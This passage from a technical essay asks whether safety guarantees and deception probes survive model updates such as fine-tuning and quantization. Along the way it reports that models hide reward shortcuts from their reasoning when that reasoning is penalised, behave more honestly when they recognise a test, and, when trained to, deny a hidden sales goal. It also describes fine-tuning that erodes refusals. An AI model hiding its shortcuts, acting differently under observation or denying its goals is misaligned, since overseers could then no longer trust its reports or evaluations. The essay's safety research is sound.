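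Duan recovered most of the lost performance by retraining the probes on the updated models. This suggests that fine-tuning usually moved the relevant information to a different direction without erasing it.

A stable ROC-AUC does not show that the distances are stable, because it depends only on the order of the scores and stays the same if every score rises by the same amount. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the thresholds of harmful-prompt probes so that they flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then kept those thresholds fixed through 16 public model updates. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although no ROC-AUC in their main comparisons changed by more than 0.0058. If the scores follow a bell curve with constant spread, this is a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations.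 A shift that large in the other direction would move many lies to the honest side of a deception probe's boundary.

Shire and Kim restored the false-alarm rate by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold, which needs no new labels. A developer could similarly recalibrate a deception probe with honest replies, but the false-alarm rate alone would not show how many lies the probe still catches. Recalibration also requires testing the updated model, so the developer is no longer relying only on the original model's margin.

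One experiment in *Rift* (2026) offers some hope that a deception probe trained on one model can work on others. The researchers described each model's internal values by their similarity to 48 shared reference examples, which made models of different sizes comparable. A probe trained on Qwen then detected deception in two other model families, but it worked less well when the researchers matched the lengths of honest and deceptive answers.

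The risk is greater if developers train the model to lower the probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a fixed probe's score can then fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. The measured distance from the boundary would grow without the model becoming more honest.

### When the visible measure improves

Google documented a similar problem with written reasoning. A penalty for shortcuts (earning reward without doing the task as intended) had accidentally applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. To estimate the effect, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. The following figures are from a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

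| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who tracked only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts. If shortcuts increased in proportion to the signs of them in the solutions, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline.

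Private reasoning is not a statement to a user, so leaving out a shortcut is not necessarily a lie. But the result suggests that an honesty margin based on what a model discloses could mislead. After an update that penalises admissions, the log-odds of admitting a lie could fall for both honest and dishonest replies, and a developer would be wrong to read the lower figure as a larger margin. Checking the solutions, as Google did, gives a measure that does not depend on how the model words its reasoning.

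### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave more honestly when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model never lies when it recognises a test and lies 30% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 40% of test prompts as tests, its measured rate of lying is 18%. An update that raises recognition to 80% lowers the measured rate to 6%, though the model still lies 30% of the time when it does not recognise a test.

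The update changed how often the model treats a prompt as a test, but not how it answers in either condition. A bound on the change estimated from ordinary prompts could miss this, and the original margins from the test set would describe only how the model behaves when it treats a prompt as a test.

Test recognition is a growing concern in current models. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety report, that the new model recognises tests much more often than its predecessors, but that the evidence on how much this affects the results is mixed. He quotes the model deciding against hijacking a compiler because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper." That reason would not apply if the model thought nobody was studying it.

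MASK avoids placeholder names such as "ABC Company" and obviously fictional settings to make its prompts less recognisable. This may work less well on newer models. Replaying real conversations gives more natural prompts, but a checker must then establish the model's belief about every claim that matters.

Reading the model's internal values does not fully avoid the problem, because beliefs can depend on context too. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, their probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. They suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to a free user. A developer who measured honesty only with free accounts could record a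 large margin but learn almost nothing about how the model treats business customers.

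## What goes wrong when the original model only just complies

When the original model's margin on an input is close to zero, almost any change can turn compliance into a violation, including changes not normally considered updates. The evidence is clearest for small networks with mathematical proofs, because researchers can construct inputs on which the proof only just holds. There is more evidence for large language models, but it is less direct.

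### Proofs that left no room for rounding

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision. Many verifiers analyze a network as if its arithmetic were exact, but the network rounds when it runs.

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this difference can break a proof. They took 64 test images, half of handwritten digits and half of objects, for which a verifier had proved that no small change to the pixels would alter the network's answer. They darkened each image until the proof only just held and would have failed if the image were darkened by another ten-millionth. Then they ran the network in five standard ways, which use the same weights but do the arithmetic differently, and searched for a small pixel change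 that altered the answer, which the proof had ruled out.

They found one in 82 of the 320 combinations of image and method. The fast Winograd method, which has larger rounding errors, failed on 32 of its 64 images, while the most reliable method failed on 8. The size of the remaining margin also mattered. The network gave a wrong answer in all 35 combinations where the correct class led by less than 0.00000083, or trailed, at the weakest point the verifier found.

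Jia and Rinard prove that inputs like these exist for any continuous network that classifies some input safely and does not put every input in the same class. As you move gradually from a safe input to one in another class, the smallest margin among nearby inputs goes from positive to negative, passing through every small positive value. A developer who defines the input domain as "everything that passes the check" therefore includes inputs with almost no margin.

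Ordinary inputs usually have a larger margin, as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) found for three image classifiers. A formally verified tool had certified that no change to the test images up to a standard distance, between 0.141 and 0.3 depending on the classifier, would alter the classifier's answer. Murray searched within that distance for images that would change the answer and found none, because rounding errors were tiny and most images had passed with slack. False certificates appeared only when the certified distance was about 0.000002 or less. With less precise 16-bit arithmetic, they appeared at distances of up to 0.009.

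Murray then made the digit classifier's rounding errors larger by adding a million to every value in its last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the tool still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. But rounding errors grew about a millionfold, and at least 24 of those certificates were now false. A similar alteration to the classifier of colour photographs made at least 370 certificates false, or 7.9%. The margins were almost the same as before, but they now had to cover a much larger error. Murray's solution is to calculate a limit on the rounding error and require each image's margin to cover that as well.

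A developer can also cause such a change by moving a verified model to different hardware. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a correct proof about the exact network need not hold for the network as it runs. They also built networks that detect the precision or order of the arithmetic and behave differently in a chosen environment with the same weights.

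### Quantization and bit width

Quantization rounds the weights themselves, so its errors are much larger. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) tested whether proofs about a small digit classifier still held after quantization. For 244 images, it checked whether changing each pixel by one or two grey levels could change the classifier's answer, first in the exact network and then in versions that stored numbers in 6 to 10 bits.

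| Bits | Accuracy | Images safe in the exact network but not after quantization |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 25.0% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 6.6% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 2.9% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 0.4% |

The exact network's accuracy was 94.7%, so the 10-bit version was slightly more accurate even though it had lost the guarantee on one image. The table shows how often the proofs failed, but Giacobbe and colleagues did not report how close each image had been to failing in the exact network, so we can't tell whether the proofs failed where the margin was small.

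More bits did not always help, since some images were safe at 7 bits but not at 9 or 10. Rounding can push a value in either direction. For example, 5/16 becomes 1/2, 1/4 or 3/8 when rounded to one, two or three binary places. A developer therefore can't assume that a proof for a coarse version covers a more precise one. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, conclude that the quantized network needs its own certificate.

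In another test, Giacobbe and colleagues studied a network that predicts students' mathematics scores out of 100. They calculated the largest possible difference in predicted score between two students who differ only in gender. It was 15 points at 10 bits, 16 at 8 bits, 17 at 7 bits and 22 at 6 bits, while the average prediction error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points. If a rule allowed a difference of at most 16 points, the 10-bit network would comply with one point to spare, but the 7-bit version would break the rule without any visible loss of accuracy.

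Some uses of a model produce inputs with small margins by design. For example, after a bank's model rejects a loan application, the bank may tell the applicant what to change to get approved. Such advice usually aims for the smallest change that works, which puts the applicant just past the decision boundary. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) proves that the advice remains valid after quantization if the margin at that point is large enough to cover the change in the model's scores. With a smaller margin, the quantized model could reject an applicant who followed the advice exactly.

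### Answers that change while accuracy stays the same

Compression has a similar effect on language models, but it may not show in a total score. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with their quantized versions on seven standard tests. Accuracy changed by at most about 2 percentage points, yet up to 13.6% of answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

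They also measured the margin of each answer in the original model, which is the probability of the model's first choice minus that of its second. Answers with small margins were the most likely to change. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, the average margin on a broad knowledge test was 0.76 for correct answers and 0.43 for incorrect ones. One form of 4-bit quantization changed 5.0% of the correct answers and 13.2% of the incorrect ones. Many of the incorrect answers that changed became correct, which roughly offset the correct answers that became incorrect. If a safety property has to hold on every input, gains on some inputs cannot make up for losses on others.

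Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for how many choices change. Felicio compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies. Both versions read the same text, and Felicio counted how often their most probable next token differed. For small changes,

*share of tokens that change ≈ ½ × density of margins near zero × average shift in the margin*

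The density is the share of tokens per nat of margin. If it is 10% per nat and compression shifts margins by 0.2 nats on average, about 1% of tokens change, which is half of 10% times 0.2. The product is halved because only a downward shift can change the choice, and compression lowered margins about as often as it raised them.

With the 16-bit arithmetic that many models use, the top two tokens were exactly tied, leaving no margin, in 0.15% to 6.21% of steps (median 1.16%), depending on the model and text. Even the smallest change can decide the outcome of these steps.

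### Refusals that change without an update

Some refusals are unstable even when nobody changes the model. In Larsen's experiment, described earlier, 18% to 28% of harmful prompts received more than one label, depending on the model. Most of this variation came from random sampling, but even at temperature zero, 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts received more than one label across five runs.

At temperature zero, the remaining variation has two likely causes. A graphics processor can do arithmetic in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding errors, and the AI judge sometimes labels the same reply differently. For Qwen 2.5, the judge alone caused the variation on at least 9 of the 81 affected prompts. Where rounding changed a reply, at least one token in it must have had a margin close to zero, so an update that shifts the scores by more than rounding does could change that reply too.

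Labels for harmful requests tended to be more consistent when the prompt contained obvious words such as "bomb" or "kill" and less consistent when it was several sentences long, though both correlations were weak. Within each model, the prompts it complied with more often were less stable. One request for harmful instructions got 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. An ordinary safety test would have counted a single refusal of that request as a pass.

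### Refusal after ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour far more than rounding does. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) cites 2023 work by Qi and colleagues as early evidence that fine-tuning can weaken refusal. Safety-trained models can become much more willing to help with harmful requests after training on a few harmful examples, and sometimes after training on harmless data.

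Asif and Mohammadi Amiri looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B. They identified a small set of directions in its internal values that are associated with refusal, then fine-tuned the model on just ten harmful examples. As training continued, harmful requests activated those directions less strongly, the directions shifted, and harmful requests succeeded more often.

Results for harmless data are more mixed. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026) fine-tuned four models on ordinary tasks and asked each version 1,840 unsafe questions. The table shows the share of replies that an AI safety classifier rated harmful, for the version that was most accurate on each task.

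| Fine-tuning task | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
| School mathematics | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Multiple-choice science questions | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

Vishnubhotla and colleagues trace much of the apparent collapse of safety in the two highest figures to a loss of ability. After training on multiple-choice questions, the Qwen models often replied to a harmful request with a single letter. The classifier rated many of these replies unsafe, although a reply of "C" gives no help with the request. Low figures need the same scrutiny, because training on yes-or-no questions also led to one-word replies that are neither refusals nor useful answers. The researchers therefore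 argue that safety scores after fine-tuning should be read alongside the model's task accuracy and the coherence of its replies.

After training on school mathematics, Llama 8B was safer than the original on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another. So even the claim that a changed model is no less safe than the original can depend on which questions the developer tests it on.

Neither fine-tuning study measured how close each request was to failing before training began, so a failure afterwards could mean that the margin was small, that the change was large, or both. Larsen's experiment did not involve an update, and Dutta et al. and Felicio measured margins for test answers and next tokens instead of safety. Guo et al. measured refusal gaps before and after fine-tuning in their layer-by-layer study, but published only averages over prompts. The margin condition is proved and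 needs no experiment, but it is still largely unknown how many requests in a real safety test have a smaller margin than ordinary fine-tuning would remove.

### How repeated updates use up a margin

A margin that covers one update may not cover several. Suppose the original model's margin on a request is 2.0 and each update can lower it by at most 0.5.

| Updates since the last measurement | Lowest possible margin | Guaranteed safe? |
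|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | yes |
| 1 | 1.5 | yes |
| 2 | 1.0 | yes |
| 3 | 0.5 | yes |
| 4 | 0 | no |

Some of the margin remains after three updates, but the fourth can use it up. In general, a margin *m* covers *n* updates of size *e* only if *n* × *e* is less than *m*. If 0.5 is the limit on the change in each score instead of the change in the margin, each update can lower the margin by 1.0, and the guarantee covers only the first update.

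A developer who compares each update only with the original margin can miss the cumulative loss. Each change of 0.5 is well below 2.0, so every update seems acceptable, but after ten of them the margin could have fallen by 5.0. OpenAI's release notes list four changes to ChatGPT's Instant models in under four months. If each had been an update of this size, a margin of 2.0 measured at the start would no longer have guaranteed compliance by the end. The total change is harder to track for open-weight models, where one developer may quantize a model that someone else merged from several fine-tuned ones, and may know only the size of the last change.

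The developer can measure the margin again to find out how many more updates it covers. For example, a true margin of 1.7 after three updates covers three more, while a margin of 0.6 covers only one. However, the developer has to measure it on every relevant input, which loses part of the work saved by verifying only the change. The developer can instead bound the total difference between the newest version and the original. This bound can be smaller than the sum of the separate bounds because some updates partly undo earlier ones.

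Limits on KL divergence need particular care because the total divergence after several updates can exceed the sum of the individual divergences. For small updates in the same direction, the total grows roughly with the square of the number of updates, so four updates of 0.01 nats each can take the model about 0.16 nats from the original, although they sum to only 0.04. Total variation distances are easier to handle because the total never exceeds the sum.

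An update can also reduce the margin without causing failures, so passing the same safety test after each update does not show that the margin is intact. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri describe how fine-tuning could push a model's internal values towards the edge of the region associated with refusal. The model would still refuse, but a smaller change could then stop it from refusing.

### When updates are far from the worst case

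All of these calculations allow for the most harmful update within the bound, but evidence from compression suggests that real updates are rarely so harmful. Felicio derived a limit on how many tokens could change for a given total variation distance, and the compressed models typically reached only 16% of it. Compression affected the margins much as random noise would.

Refusal can also survive severe compression. In *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026), Qwen3.6-27B still refused 98% of directly harmful requests when compressed to as little as 1.13 bits per weight. Wide refusal margins would explain this, though a refusal rate alone cannot confirm them. An independent AI judge found stereotypes in roughly a quarter of the same models' open-ended answers. The rate was already 24% in the least compressed of the three versions it scored, so that version had no margin to preserve on many of those questions.

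But even a typical update can make a model stop complying when the margin is close to zero, because a small shift in the wrong direction is enough. Suppose an update shifts each margin by a random amount from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5.

| Original margin | Chance of a violation after one update | Chance after four independent updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% | 46% |
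| 0.5 | 16% | 31% |
| 1.0 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 2.0 | 0.003% | 2.3% |

Whether the update is random or deliberately harmful matters a great deal for a request with a margin of 2.0. But a request with a margin of 0.1 is almost as likely to fail as not, even when the update is random.

The comparison with random noise may not hold for fine-tuning either. Felicio did not test it and warns that it "must be checked, not assumed". Chen and colleagues found that some fine-tuning directions damage safety much faster than random ones. Successive rounds of fine-tuning may also have the same aim, such as making the model more willing to help, and their effects on a refusal margin would then add up instead of cancelling.

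Compressed models that differ from the original by similar amounts can also perform very differently. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B in two ways that changed its next-token choices at nearly the same rate on a set of mathematics problems. The share of problems solved fell by 33.3 percentage points in one version and rose by 4.8 points in the other. A developer who knew only how many choices had changed could not have told which version had got worse.

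Even if an update is random, someone may choose the inputs on purpose. Jia and Rinard looked for images on which the proof barely held, and people who want a chatbot's help with something harmful can keep rewording a request until it works.

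## Options when the margin is small or unknown

If a model's margins are too small to cover an update, or were never measured, the developer's options include testing the updated model, limiting the update, and changing the model before or after the update.

### Retesting only the inputs at risk

The margin condition guarantees the property for every input whose margin, *m(x)*, is larger than *e(x)*, the most the update can reduce it. The developer can therefore test the updated model only on the remaining inputs, where *m(x) ≤ e(x)*. If the model passes on all of them, the property holds on the whole domain. This works however small the smallest margin is, but the developer must know every input's margin or a proven lower limit on it.

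For example, the form with three menus described earlier has 30,000 possible inputs. If an update can lower margins by at most 0.4, and 600 inputs have a margin of 0.4 or less, the developer has to retest those 600, or 2% of the total. One run per input is enough if the model always gives the same reply to the same input.

Testing a model that samples its replies takes many more replies per input. About 3,000 replies to one input without a failure give 95% confidence that its failure rate is below a limit of 0.1%. But if all 600 inputs had failure rates just over the limit, about 30 would still pass this test. To be 95% confident about all 600 together, the developer needs about 9,400 replies to each without a failure, or 5.6 million in total.

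For open-ended prompts, nobody can list every input with a small margin. If 0.2% of requests have too little margin and a search finds 95% of them, the ones it misses make up 100 in every million requests. Those have neither a guarantee nor a test, and the developer would not know that the search had missed them. Retesting the known small-margin inputs is still a good way to find failures early, but it cannot establish the property for every input.

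### Accepting a weaker claim or repeating the full check

A developer can settle for showing that the updated model is no worse than the original. This needs either a signed bound or a direct comparison of the two models, and it leaves the original's failures in place.

A direct comparison usually allows a small rise in the failure rate. If both models fail 2% of the time, the developer needs about 9,700 independent replies from each to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rate has risen by no more than 0.5 percentage points. Halving that tolerance quadruples the number of replies needed. The tolerances also add up, so ten updates that each pass this test could together raise the failure rate by 5 percentage points.

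Repeating the full check on the updated model needs no margin or bound on the change, and it is the only option here that does not depend on the original model. It takes as much work as the first check, which may be several weeks. If the developer records margins this time instead of only passes and failures, later updates may take less work to verify.

### Restricting the update

The developer can also make the update smaller. If an update changes only a model's output layer, applying half of each weight change halves the effect on every score. An update that required a margin of 0.6 then requires only 0.3, but the developer may lose much of the improvement the update was meant to bring.

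Projecting the weights into a certified box gives a proven limit, but the box is usually very narrow for deep networks, so researchers have tried looser restrictions that leave more room for training.

*AsFT* treats the difference in weights between a safety-trained model and its version without safety training as a safe direction. During fine-tuning, it penalizes weight changes at right angles to that direction. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, varying the harmful share from 0% to 20%. On average, the model gave unsafe replies to 21.5% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.1% with the penalty. Accuracy on the new task was about the same.

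The evidence that the safe direction is special is weaker than the test results. Harmful fine-tuning moved the weights almost exactly at right angles to that direction, but random changes also came within half a degree of a right angle. Even with the penalty, training can still move the weights a long way if doing so improves the task score enough, so a developer who uses it has no bound on the change to compare with the margin.

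Peng, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) that a method should restrict both the weights and the activations, the values passing through the network. Suppose a layer multiplies an incoming value of 3 by a weight of 2, giving 6. An update raises the weight to 2.5, and changes in earlier layers raise the incoming value to 4, so the result is now 10. The new value alone would add 2, the new weight alone would add 1.5, and their combination adds the remaining 0.5, so holding only one of them fixed would still let the result change.

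Their method, CWAC, has two parts:

- It records the values that enter certain layers when the original model refuses harmful prompts. It then allows weight changes only in directions that those values barely use, so the layers should respond to the prompts almost as before.
- It identifies internal features associated with refusal and penalises changes in them on a sample of harmful prompts.

They fine-tuned four models on three ordinary tasks and measured how often each gave an unsafe reply to harmful prompts it had not seen in training. The table gives averages over the tasks.

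| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | AsFT | CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5% | 18.9% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0% | 17.6% | 9.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5% | 33.7% | 24.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2% | 29.5% | 10.1% |

CWAC kept accuracy on the new tasks close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. But the models still gave unsafe replies to roughly a tenth to a quarter of the prompts, so none of them satisfied a property that must hold on every input. The protection also depended on the training settings, and larger training steps raised CWAC's rate of unsafe replies from 35% to 68%.

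Their mathematical argument does not bound how much the model changes. It leaves out the combined effect, which was 0.5 in the example, and the restrictions are fitted to sampled prompts, so a harmful request worded differently may produce internal values in directions the method left unrestricted. On a fixed prompt, the values entering a layer change only if weights in earlier layers change, so a tight enough limit on weight changes in every layer would also limit changes in the values. The claim that restricting weights is never enough is therefore too strong, although such a tight limit would leave little room for training.

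A simpler restriction is to freeze the layers that seem most important for refusal. In October 2026, *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* reported a test of this on six models. The researchers first weakened refusal with harmful fine-tuning. They then found how deep into each model they had to copy the original's internal values to restore refusal. Finally, they froze every layer up to that depth in the original model and repeated the harmful fine-tuning.

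Refusal still fell almost to zero in all six models, because the training could remove it through the unfrozen layers. But a safety classifier rated fewer replies unsafe after training with frozen layers than after unrestricted training. Freezing also preserved much more refusal in some models when the training data contained only a few harmful examples, as might happen by accident. So freezing layers can reduce damage from small mistakes in the data, but it does not limit how far the model's output can move.

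### Enlarging the margin first

If the original model has too little margin, the developer can train it further before making the planned update. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 steps of ordinary safety training, followed by a short refinement designed to make its safety less sensitive to changes in the weights.

Each refinement step compares the model's training loss with random noise added to the weights and with the same noise subtracted from them. If the loss is 0.40 with the noise added and 0.50 with it subtracted, the step moves the weights slightly in the direction of the added noise. Repeating this with new noise favours weights that still perform well when changed slightly. The researchers applied it mainly to the layers where noise and quantization had damaged safety most.

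They tested each version on harmful requests from the HarmBench collection, with and without changes to the model. The table shows the share of requests that received a reply that the classifier Llama Guard 3 rated unsafe.

| Change to the model | Original | After safety training | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 4-bit weights | 18.3% | 8.3% | 7.3% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 37.0% | 25.0% | 17.7% |
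| Strong noise in the weights | 22.3% | 10.7% | 9.7% |

Ordinary safety training brought most of the improvement. The refinement helped substantially under the most severe quantization, but otherwise lowered the rate by only about one percentage point. By a different measure, the share of replies without a refusal phrase, results under weight noise rose from 14.7% to 15.6%. The refinement added only about 13% to the training time.

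These results show that tolerance increased on average, but they don't show that the smallest margin grew. The training loss averages over prompts and random noise, and so does Liu and colleagues' theorem about the benefit of a refinement step. An average can rise while the smallest margin stays the same. For example, if three prompts have margins of 0.1, 2 and 3, raising the last two by 1 increases the average from 1.7 to about 2.4 but leaves the smallest at 0.1.

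Liu and colleagues did not report margins for individual prompts, but the refined model gave unsafe replies to 5.7% of requests before anyone added noise or quantized it. If the classifier was right about even one of these replies, the smallest margin for a property that forbids all unsafe replies was still negative. To raise it, the developer would have to find the weakest prompts and train specifically on them, which again depends on a complete search.

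Training for a larger margin also changes the model, so the developer has to check the new model fully and measure its margins before using it as the original in change-based verification. This extra work makes the most sense when the developer expects to release many later versions.

### Repairing the model afterwards

Another approach is to let the update weaken safety and then try to restore it. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this by editing the weights directly. Its method, SPECTRA, finds the direction in the original model's internal values that best separates refusal from compliance. It then changes the fine-tuned model's weights so that harmful inputs push its internal values further in that direction. The edit should have little effect on harmless inputs.

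The repair was applied to five public models that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded before and after it. GCG is an automated attack that adds optimised text to a request.

| Fine-tuned model | Harmful requests in its own field | GCG attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8% → 11.6% | 31% → 6% |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% → 6.5% | 66% → 43% |
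| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% → 7.1% | 62% → 47% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0% → 5.4% | 36% → 0% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% → 7.0% | 66% → 1% |

The repair changed the rate of false refusals only slightly, by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points. But two other attacks succeeded as often as before on the Llama 2 finance model, and the success rate of one attack on the Gemma 2 finance model rose from 8% to 10%. Chhabra and colleagues also chose different settings for each model, so settings that worked for one fine-tuned version may not work for another.

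*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* describes a way to repair a fine-tuned model with further training that makes harmful replies less likely while limiting the loss of performance on the new task. For Llama-3.1 8B, the rate of harmful replies was 1.4% originally, 25.5% after fine-tuning and 3.0% after the repair.

A harder test showed a larger remaining loss of safety. The researchers started each of the model's replies with four tokens that were not a refusal and let it continue. The original model then gave harmful replies 47.4% of the time, compared with 78.4% after fine-tuning and 63.0% after the repair. A developer who used only the ordinary test might conclude that the repair had restored nearly all of the original model's safety.

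A repair changes the weights again, so any check of the fine-tuned model no longer applies. The developer needs either a new check of the repaired model or a bound on the total change from the original that is smaller than the original's margins. Bounding only the repair is not enough, because the fine-tuned model already failed on some inputs.

### What the EU and US rules require

Regulators already let developers reuse earlier evidence about a model, but the EU and US rules ask for different things in return.

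Under the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), developers can retest selectively because they need not duplicate parts of earlier risk assessments that are "still appropriate". They run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training, and widen the assessment or repeat it in full if the results give cause for concern. The Code does not define "still appropriate" by comparing a bound on the change with the original model's safety margin.

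Measure 4.1 of the Code requires developers to include a safety margin when deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must suit the risk and allow for errors in the assessment, later changes such as improved capabilities, and safeguards that work less well than expected.

The original model therefore needs a margin in its estimated level of risk, rather than in its output on each input. For example, a developer might judge a model dangerous if it scores 50% on a test of weapons knowledge, and accept only models that score below 40%. The 10-point gap does not measure how close the model is to answering a particular harmful request. The Code also does not set a size for the margin or tie it to a proven limit on later updates.

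The rule for "similarly safe or safer" models requires a margin in the comparison but not always in the reference model. A reference model that qualified through a full risk assessment has the margin that Measure 4.1 requires, but one that qualified because it was on the market before the Code may have no documented margin. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers also don't have to publish summaries of the safety framework and model report for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

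The Code is voluntary, and this part concerns only the most advanced models. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, its chairs explain that they drafted it assuming about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the underlying legal duties. Most fine-tuned and compressed models shared online would therefore fall outside it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a different system for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan together with its application to sell the device. The FDA's guidance recommends that the plan contain three things, as the Federal Register (2024) notice sets out:

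- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact.

If the FDA accepts a manufacturer's predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance.

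The plan specifies in advance which changes the manufacturer may make and how it will validate them, so the evidence for safety comes mainly from testing the modified device. None of the plan's three parts is a safety margin in the original device, so a device that only just met its requirements could still have a plan, although its modified versions would be more likely to fail validation.

As with a no-worse claim, the choice of pass mark matters because small losses can add up over several updates. Suppose a device must detect at least 90% of tumours and currently detects 94%. If the plan lets each version detect up to 1 percentage point fewer than the one before, five updates could lower the rate to 89%. Requiring every version to detect at least 90% would prevent this.

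### A decision procedure, applied to one update

In this invented example, a small neural network decides whether a delivery robot brakes. Whenever an obstacle is within two metres, "brake" must score higher than "drive". The developer has divided the relevant sensor readings into 10,000 regions, and a verifier has proved a lower limit on the margin in each. The proofs took two minutes per region, or about 333 hours in total. The developer now fine-tunes the network to brake earlier on wet roads.

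1. Check that the original proof covers every relevant input. The robot has the same sensors and the same range of readings as before, so the 10,000 regions still cover the domain. A new sensor would require a new proof.
2. Bound the change in the same units as the margin. A differential verifier takes 10 hours to prove that no score moves by more than 0.15 anywhere in the domain. The margin can therefore fall by up to 0.30.
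3. Compare the bound with the margins. The proven margin is above 0.30 in 9,400 regions, and these need no further work.
4. Retest the rest, or run the full check if the list is too long or incomplete. The verifier takes 20 hours to examine the other 600 regions. It proves that the network is safe in 588 and finds real violations in 12.
5. Decide what to do about the failures. The robot has to brake in all 12 regions, so the developer cannot exclude them or settle for a no-worse claim. The developer trains the network further on examples from those regions.
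6. Treat the repair as a new update. Another 10-hour run shows that the scores of the repaired network differ from the original's by at most 0.20, so the margin can fall by up to 0.40. In 850 regions the original margin is 0.40 or less. The verifier proves all of them safe in about 28 hours. The 588 earlier proofs do not count, because they concern different weights.

The repaired network satisfies the property on the whole domain. The original margins cover 9,150 regions, and new proofs cover the other 850. Verification took about 68 hours, compared with 667 hours for full proofs of the fine-tuned and repaired networks.

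A chatbot that accepts any prompt would fail the first step, so its developer would have to either restrict the domain or retest each updated model and report an estimated failure rate.
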